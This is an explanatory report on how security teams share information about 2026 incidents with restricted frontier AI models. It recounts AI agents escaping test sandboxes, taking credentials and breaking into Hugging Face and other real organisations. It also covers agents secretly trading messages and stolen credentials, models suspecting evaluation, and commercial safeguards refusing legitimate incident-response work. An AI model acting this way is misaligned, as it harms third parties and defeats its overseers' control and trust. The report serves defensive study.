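# How security practitioners share information about incidents involving restricted frontier AI models

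## What restricted models are, what counts as an incident, and how security teams share

A restricted frontier AI model is among the most capable of its day and is available only to vetted outside organisations or only to staff at its developer, the company that built it and controls access to it. During 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models, chiefly because the models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of these models have since been involved in security incidents, and network defenders want to know which accounts or addresses to look for, how the intruder or the model got in, and whether their own systems are open to the same thing. They depend on a few parties for the answers because outsiders cannot test the models themselves. Security teams have exchanged warnings about ordinary attacks for decades, and much of the argument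 over restricted models is about how far those practices apply to incidents involving them.

### Why developers hold some models back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched a scheme giving selected organisations access, the company said it was restricting the model because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had survived for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

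A team that can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit it, and no filter cleanly separates the two purposes. Anthropic therefore limited access to selected organisations. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, with better representation of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before joining. The company also acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

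OpenAI took a similar course but started from a different view of who should get access. It released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. In May it launched Daybreak, now the name of its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders a restricted model or reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's report on the launch quoted the company's view that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In principle, OpenAI checks who applicants are and what they intend to do, and admits as many as it can. Some researchers think it still admits too few. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays their complaint that limits on the programme's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download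 and alter.

### Who has access now

Access has changed several times since April. In June, a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos-class models worldwide, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. By 21 August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way for defenders to benefit from the model without direct access to it. Customers of a security product that uses Mythos receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot prompt the model themselves.

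The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had until then loosened the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Daybreak has two tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and OpenAI's customer overview of Daybreak, as both stood in late 2026.

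| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws; no default limit on users |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only, after a review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; up to 25 users |
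| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models; no specialised cyber model |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations only | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Former Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Independent researchers can now apply for access to Mythos through Defense Access, using a passport and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, but Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber itself went at first to a small number of approved customers. A restricted model in December 2026 may therefore have far more users than the fifty or so organisations that had access in the spring, and any of those users could witness or cause an incident.

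A thief would gain much more from some access tiers than from others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model five attempts at each of ten multistage attack exercises. With ordinary safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the model completed four. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none and the model completed 34.

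A restricted model can also share its underlying model with a public one. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 for vetted users and Fable 5.2 for everyone else. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone who got past them would have something close to the restricted model without using a restricted account.

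### Three kinds of incident, and who holds the evidence

An incident here means unauthorised access to a restricted model, harmful use of it, or an action the model takes against systems it had no permission to interact with. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no outside harm.

Outsiders may gain access to a restricted model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports, citing Bloomberg, that in April 2026 members of a Discord group used Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. In such an intrusion, the developer has the prompts, the model's answers and the account records, while the vendor or partner whose systems the intruders used has the sign-in logs. If the intruders only play with the model and don't touch anyone else's network, nobody outside those two companies has any trace of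 the incident.

A permitted user may misuse the model. Suppose a bank hires a firm with Red Team Access to attack the bank's own network, and the firm uses the model to attack the bank's competitor. Both developers forbid this, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. The competitor, the firm and the developer each hold different evidence. The competitor has network traces, such as the address the attack came from and the files it left behind, but can't tell from them whether the attacker used a model, or which one. The firm knows who used the model and what the contract allowed. The developer can read the prompts, but a prompt to probe a network looks much the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed.

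What the developer can read also depends on what data it keeps. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models may use the programme without retention. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control. This would appeal to a bank with confidential data, but it would leave part of the record with the organisation whose staff might be under suspicion, and an investigator would have to ask that organisation first.

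A model may itself attack outside systems, even with no customer involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. In such a case, the developer can best explain why the attack happened, because it has the model's instructions, its intermediate reasoning and the design of the test. The victim sees an intrusion and at first has no reason to suspect that an AI model carried it out.

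Developers now test for this behaviour. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

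### What security teams pass on

The smallest useful item that teams share is an indicator, a concrete trace of an intrusion that others can search for in their own records, such as an address, an account name, a file's fingerprint or a stolen credential. Indicators need little explanation and a machine can check them in seconds, but attackers can change them. A method, which is an account of how the attacker worked from entry to exit, stays useful for longer because defenders can use it to look for the same conduct from a different address. Teams also tell each other about near misses, lessons from changing their own defences, and flaws, meaning weaknesses in software or in a model's safeguards that need fixing. Threat intelligence is this kind of material about attackers, gathered and prepared by analysts so that defenders can act on it.

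The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, they exchange information about flaws, threats to their models, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's newly found skill at attacking networks. AI developers added this last category, which has no close parallel in ordinary security. It lets members report that a model can do something dangerous before anyone has used it to do so. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the arrangement.

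Most of this material harms somebody if it travels too far. The attacker learns that defenders have noticed, or the victim's name reaches the press. Security teams manage the risk with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels by which the source of a piece of information sets how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, maintains the protocol, and the current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022. FIRST (2022) recognises four labels and no others:

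- TLP:RED confines the information to the people in the exchange. Recipients may not share it with anyone outside the meeting or conversation in which the source disclosed it, as Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, the version in use at an Italian power company, puts the rule.
- TLP:AMBER permits recipients to tell those who need to know within their own organisation and among its clients. A source that wants the information to stop at the organisation writes TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a variant that CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed among the main changes in version 2.0.
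- TLP:GREEN permits recipients to share within their community, meaning peers and trusted partners, but not to publish.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. It replaced the older TLP:WHITE.

Suppose a developer notices that somebody has used a partner's stolen key to reach a restricted model from an unfamiliar IP address. The developer cancels the key and sends the address, marked TLP:AMBER, to a firm that runs security for forty hospitals. The firm's analysts search their own logs for it. Because AMBER allows sharing with clients, they may also send it to the hospitals that need to check their networks. One hospital finds that the same address tried its staff login page two days earlier. It tells the firm, which gets permission to pass this on, and the developer learns that the intruder has other targets. The firm may not post the address to an industry mailing list or give it to a rival security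 company. If it thinks others need the warning, it must ask the developer for a wider label. If the developer had marked the address TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the firm could not have sent it to the hospitals, and the login attempt would probably have gone unnoticed.

Breaching a TLP label is not in itself grounds for a lawsuit. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) says that TLP is not legally binding and describes it as a way of communicating expectations. Some groups require their members to follow it. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (a membership body through which an industry exchanges threat information), has written TLP into its operating rules. Otherwise the sanction is social, and a team that leaks an AMBER warning can expect to receive fewer of them.

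### The customs behind the labels

The source controls what recipients may do with the information. Millar, an adviser at CISA who helped to lead FIRST's work on the protocol, credits the label's simplicity, because the originator picks a colour and everyone immediately understands the limits. A company that has just suffered a break-in will share information sooner if it can decide who else may receive it.

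Security practitioners customarily tell affected parties first. For software flaws, the established way to do this is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the party that can fix the flaw and tells the public later, usually after an agreed period. Anthropic followed this practice when it launched Glasswing. It described flaws that maintainers had already patched, and for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once a fix exists and Anthropic releases them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details when it published the hash.

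This pattern suits flaws better than incidents, because a flaw has an owner who can fix it. When a restricted model breaks into someone's network, the party that must warn the victim may itself be at fault, and it may not know all the victims. The custom still establishes whom to contact first, but it sets no agreed date for telling everyone else.

Members contribute information as well as receive it, and they protect their sources. The Frontier Model Forum treats the exchange as inherently two-way and warns that its value "erodes quickly" once participants fear that sharing could bring a regulator's penalty, help a competitor or lead to a lawsuit. A team may remove a victim's name from a report and keep only the details others can search for. Glasswing also asked its partners to share information, but only "to the extent they're able", so each partner could choose not to.

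### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Information sharing is a voluntary, ongoing exchange among peers, with information moving in several directions so that everyone learns. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of a qualifying event within a set period after it happens, usually because a law requires it. The information goes one way, to the authority. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often before anyone understands what happened.

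In the stolen key example, the developer responds by canceling the key and reading the logs. It shares by sending the address to the security firm. If the law in its jurisdiction counts the theft as a qualifying event, the developer also reports it to a regulator, in a notice the hospitals may never see. Doing one of these does not fulfill the others. Reporting to the regulator does not warn the hospitals, and even hospitals that have been warned cannot compel the developer to explain how it lost the key.

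The Frontier Model Forum argues that the law should also keep the three separate. It says companies would mention fewer near misses in sharing groups if doing so could trigger a duty to report, and that reports due too soon would contain guesses. It also cautions that a duty to report does not by itself give the authority any capacity to act. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so a narrow duty suits them. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum noted that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

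### Four views of who should tell whom

Practitioners who accept these definitions still disagree about what should happen after an incident with a restricted model. Some want the developer and the victim to publish early and openly, because any network could be attacked next and most defenders aren't in the groups that receive private warnings. Others would let the developer decide what to release and when, since it holds the prompts and logs and can best judge which details would help an attacker. Others would share the details with closed groups of trusted members, under labels like those of TLP, so that defenders can act before the public knows. Still others doubt that any voluntary arrangement will work, and want outside investigators to examine the developer's records themselves and the law to require companies to report.

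## The case for publishing early and openly

Those who favour early publication want the developer and the victim to describe an incident within days, before either has all the facts, and to correct the account as they learn more. Each holds part of the evidence but may not know that the other is involved, in which case it can't send a private warning. A public notice can still reach the other party, and it lets other companies check their own systems. Readers who know more may also spot mistakes in the notice.

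Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued for early and open publication after OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems in July 2026. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the attack for the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Both companies later published long timelines, which show fairly precisely what each knew on a given day and which shared facts were new to the other.

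### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

The published timelines disagree on a few dates. The software developer Simon Willison built one from OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives 17 July. The dates below follow the technical report because it came later and OpenAI had outside advisers check its key findings.

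Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company said that an autonomous system of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had entered through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets, taken credentials and reached some internal data. It was still checking whether the agents had touched customers' data. It didn't know which model had powered them, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with none. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The notice contained no address, server name or account name that another company could search for.

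On 17 July, after learning of the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At that point neither company had any reason to compare evidence with the other, and OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own research network.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd behaviour by accounts tied to Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally to supply its agents with software packages. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write working exploits. Within about six hours they began stopping the runs, though they still saw no link to Hugging Face.

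The link emerged on 20 July, through a routine request from OpenAI to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, at a service OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had shown an intruder taking them. It added that its evidence also included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

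The three matches differed in strength. The overlap in credentials showed only that there might have been a single incident, because two thieves can steal the same credential. The name of an OpenAI server in the victim's records was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The shared storage account then linked the files OpenAI had preserved to the intrusion Hugging Face had reconstructed. Outsiders did not yet know any of this. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), also of 20 July, reported that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

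A day later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals for the test, had looked for the ExploitGym solutions and concluded that Hugging Face might host them. Both of Hugging Face's guesses had been wrong, since no outside attacker had misused a model.

The notice of 16 July deserves little credit for this result. OpenAI called on 20 July because it had found another company's credentials, and would have had the same reason to call if Hugging Face had published nothing. The decisive facts passed privately between two response teams. The notice told OpenAI that Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in, which must have made the answer easier to interpret, but it gave OpenAI nothing to search for.

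A fuller notice might have alerted OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had already extracted indicators from its logs. If these included the server name, and Hugging Face had published it or mentioned it when OpenAI enquired on the 17th, OpenAI could have recognised its own machine two days before its alarm went off. An earlier warning might have prevented what happened on the 19th, when the agents took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face would have had a reason to hesitate over naming the server in public, since intruders often work from machines that belong to other victims, and asking the owner privately carried less risk.

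### Corrections and additions

Both companies' first published accounts were incomplete and in places misleading. Supporters of early publication accept this drawback as long as corrections follow.

Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. During its response, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and it used these to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It could now answer the question about customers that it had left open on 16 July. The agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym, and some operational records of search queries. Without OpenAI's disclosure, which named the test, it would have been hard to explain why the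 agents chose those five datasets from everything on the site.

OpenAI revised its statement on 28 July. On 21 July it had described the more capable model as "pre-release", which suggested that it planned to release the model. It now said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also named Artifactory as the software the agents had escaped through, and disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. OpenAI said it was telling the owners of such services directly.

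People outside OpenAI wanted more information sooner. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way. Five days later, an article by Forlini (2026) was headlined *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. All of OpenAI's July statements left out one central fact, that agents working on separate tasks had been passing each other messages, stolen credentials and techniques. OpenAI described this improvised message board in August, at Black Hat and then in the technical report.

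The statement of 21 July also made OpenAI look better than the facts warranted. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The team had found an attack on OpenAI's own Artifactory server, and it learned of the connection to Hugging Face by talking to the victim. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Whoever publishes early gets the first chance to frame the story, and any contradicting evidence may take weeks to appear. In this case, OpenAI published that evidence itself five weeks later.

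Partial accounts can also mislead readers. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, listed the two notices in a table as separate attacks, one by an "unknown threat actor" seeking credentials and the other by OpenAI's models seeking a test score. A security chief who relied on the table would have believed that a criminal group with the same abilities was still at large. The mistake was avoidable, since OpenAI had named Hugging Face's incident in the first paragraph of its notice, but it shows why a second notice should clearly identify the earlier one it explains.

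### What other organisations did with the published accounts

The best evidence for early publication is that OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own test records for the same problem (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs.

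The cause differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In one case a model took data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. By the time it published on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out. Anthropic needed only the general pattern from OpenAI's statement, that a model under test had reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed. The statement contained no indicator that would have helped Anthropic or the victims.

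Publication also helped outsiders to recognise signs of agent activity, though the evidence for this is thinner. Willison (2026) describes how independent researchers later found that other OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. By then people outside the company knew that its agents did such things, so they would readily suspect an agent of writing a page of cryptic notes that might once have passed for spam. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no sign of agents attacking third parties in a first scan of its own tests.

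Ordinary defenders got the useful material from intermediaries. The security company Elastic turned the published accounts into guidance on detecting such an agent. JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory after OpenAI reported them privately. In JFrog's release notes, Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff. Other companies that run Artifactory could then see from the public accounts why they should update it quickly.

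The most ambitious of these efforts was a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, and its community of chief information security officers. The Alliance held a call on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, at which nearly 700 security chiefs heard a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). More than 50 of them and other security leaders then contributed to the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem*, which came out four days later and is free to download.

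The participants concluded that conventional controls remain necessary but will not stop an agent that tries every available path to its goal. They advised that within a week, a company should list its agents that can execute code or hold credentials, cut the riskiest off from the internet by default, and give each an emergency shutdown that works independently. Within a month, it should test whether it has an AI model that will analyse malicious code during a live attack. Within a quarter, it should rehearse several scenarios, including one in which its own agent attacks somebody else.

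The post-mortem includes advice that could only have come from people who had handled the evidence. According to SANS, a security training organisation whose staff helped write it, the roughly 17,000 events in Hugging Face's logs included the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like real malware. An analyst who treated all these traces as real would have investigated break-ins that never happened. The post-mortem therefore recommends that teams use AI to filter such material before it reaches a human, and rebuild machines from clean copies when they can't tell which steps actually happened.

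Speed limited the post-mortem too. The alliance finished it before OpenAI had publicly described the message board, so its advice to companies on containing agents didn't cover how these agents had pooled their discoveries across separate test runs. The alliance also called the intrusion the first publicly documented fully autonomous cyberattack. That is doubtful, because Fortune (2026) had reported a week earlier that the security company Sysdig said it had documented fully autonomous ransomware at the start of July. The post-mortem's large audience doesn't show that anyone's defences improved. Anthropic's review is stronger evidence because it led to identifiable victims learning of break-ins they had missed.

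### Models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face used its notice to report a problem that no other company would have known to look for. Its responders had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting the intruder's actual commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face, which did not name the providers, wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

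The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Because the work stayed in-house, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised choosing a capable model that you can run yourself and testing it before an incident.

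The Cloud Security Alliance repeated this advice to its members and compared such a model to an incident-response retainer, a contract for emergency help arranged in advance. SANS was blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The exception process is a developer's promise to lift the safeguards for defenders who apply.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, a change it announced on 21 July. This helped one victim after the attack was over. Developers have since widened such schemes, and Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers this kind of work. But Anthropic's target wait of two days for individual applicants would still be too long during an attack. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A defender would need to have applied already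 or have an open-weight model ready. Even that fallback depends on policy. In July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

The refusals are a good example of why it helps to publish early. The lesson from them didn't depend on who the attacker was, so Hugging Face could report it on 16 July, before it knew about OpenAI's involvement, and other companies could act on it the same day.

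### METR's near misses

Companies can also publish their near misses. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two attempted attacks on its own systems. METR is an attractive target because developers give it access to unreleased models and models without safeguards.

In March, an attacker stole a key that gave access to public models. A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal server, and a fault in AI-written code had silently switched off its login check. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time, which the developer had given METR for free. METR explains that it didn't notice because its tests normally use enormous amounts of model time and produce many spurious errors, it wasn't paying the bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Once METR understood what had happened, it told the developer.

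In May, METR received a tip that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it and might be seeking access to frontier models. The attackers were using agents to probe its public services. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. After the tip, METR switched off nearly all its public services. A few days later, without noticing the bug, it restored the service that had exposed the database. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR's evidence suggests that the attackers did not exploit it.

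METR published both events because it thinks others benefit from seeing what such incidents look like in practice. Even without indicators, a laboratory or test firm can use the account to check whether its researchers keep keys on personal servers and whether anyone would notice a sudden surge in the use of a free key. METR also explains that the thief probably found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for hastily built AI tools.

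The account is better evidence for publishing openly than for publishing early. METR published about five months after the theft and nearly four months after the probing began. In the meantime, the protection came from a private tip and a private bug report. Before publishing, METR also showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

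OpenAI had near misses of its own before July and published none of them at the time. The technical report contains the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in Artifactory; one used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file | Describes no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory; others used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
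| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory; scanned the research network | Investigated an alert about the scan; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | Found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, revoked credentials |
| 6–7 July | | Told JFrog privately about one flaw; resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | Detected nothing until 19 July |

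OpenAI publicly admitted its role 56 days after 26 May, and Hugging Face published its notice on the 51st day. For most of the delay, the relevant evidence was inside OpenAI, and the people who could have acted on it either didn't have it or didn't understand it. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That figure comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test on an incident it had already studied. Even so, a day's warning inside OpenAI would probably have helped more than any notice, since OpenAI could have stopped the tests.

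Hugging Face's detection also had a gap. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's AI-based monitoring connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face's 16 July notice is consistent with this, since the repairs it lists include a change that gets a serious signal to a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

If OpenAI had published what its team saw in late May, Hugging Face would have learned that agents were picking up its users' tokens from public places and using them to write to its site, and it could have searched for other exposed tokens. The July intrusion began with 14 such tokens, which an agent found in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Removing them would have closed that way in, but the flaws in the dataset machinery would have remained, and agents that had worked for days on a single task might well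 have found another. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity with the July intrusion, so the benefit would have come from fixing a weakness common to both rather than from catching the same intruder early.

Anthropic might have gained more from early publication. It found its three cases within two days once it had a reason to look, and a public description of the pattern in late May would have given it that reason eight weeks earlier. Its April break-in had already happened by then, but the victim would have heard about it sooner.

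The JFrog case is harder for advocates of openness. Publishing a working route through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, before a fix existed would have exposed every other company that used it, so OpenAI would have needed to tell JFrog privately first, as it did in July. OpenAI could still have said publicly that its agents were escaping through a package server, without explaining how.

All of this assumes that somebody at OpenAI understood what there was to publish. The responders who looked into the alert on 27 June already knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the outage a week later either didn't know about the board or didn't see why it mattered, and they allowed the tests to restart. A memo that reached the right people inside the company could have fixed this without any public notice. A habit of publishing near misses might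 have led someone to write that memo, because publishing requires someone to collect the facts and sign the text. But this is a guess about how organisations behave, and this case doesn't test it.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping tests so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has promised less about notifying affected parties. In the technical report, it commits to settling who inside the company decides on notifying them "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to judge when notification is appropriate.

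## The case for letting the developer decide what is released

Anthropic and OpenAI have both largely kept the decision about what to release for themselves, and they have reasons beyond avoiding embarrassment. A developer can search its records across many customers at once, which no single customer or victim can do. It may need a few days to study an intruder before the intruder realises they are being watched. Much of what customers find with a restricted model concerns unfixed software flaws, and some customers don't want attackers to know they have the model. On this view, outsiders should hear from the developer once it has worked out what happened and which details are safe to release, much as they do now through developers' periodic threat reports.

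### What only the developer can see

By September 2026, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of its models' sessions, for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the open internet. It found four, all built by the same outside partner, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's much smaller search in July had found three break-ins. Each victim could have seen at most one intrusion, so only someone with all the transcripts could be reasonably sure there were no others.

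This advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the transcripts, and the customers with the most to protect may ask it not to. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced for such customers in September. It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. The monitoring can flag misuse during a session, but Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching sessions months later for a pattern it had only just learned to look for, and it can't search sessions it hasn't kept.

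Transcripts are also awkward to publish because a record of a partner's session may contain the partner's source code and a list of the holes the model found in it. Releasing that to explain an incident could do more damage than the incident did. This is a good reason to withhold some logs, but it doesn't apply to everything developers have withheld. In a letter of 10 August (Casar's office, 2026), the US congressman Greg Casar and others asked Anthropic for the logs of the three break-ins. Anthropic replied two weeks later, and Casar's office called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter on 2 September. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

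Those logs came from Anthropic's own tests, so customer confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding them, although someone would have had to remove any data the models took from the victims. The number Casar asked for would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic did sign an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which it announced with its own review of the incidents. It was evidently willing to show the material to outsiders if it could choose them.

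### Flaws that nobody has fixed

The argument for delay is easiest to accept when a model has found flaws in other people's software. Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the company's public dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed flaws across 281 open-source projects on 22 May. Small teams maintain many such projects and can handle only so many reports at once. If Anthropic published the details immediately, attackers would know where to look before users had a patch to install.

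Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts. In its May update, it described the industry convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears, and said its own policy followed this. The policy on Anthropic's website gives shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is out. The company can depart from these targets if it sees a compelling security reason.

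Outsiders can't check a developer's claims about its model while the details stay secret. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that something in the data looked wrong to him. He called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic acknowledged part of the difficulty in May, when it wrote that disclosed flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what the newest models can do.

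### The April access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), this person supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, and said that the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. According to the same account, the group had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

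The group reportedly got access by using one member's position at an Anthropic contractor and guessing where to find the model, with help from an earlier leak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the members still had access when Bloomberg published, so they had it for at least two weeks.

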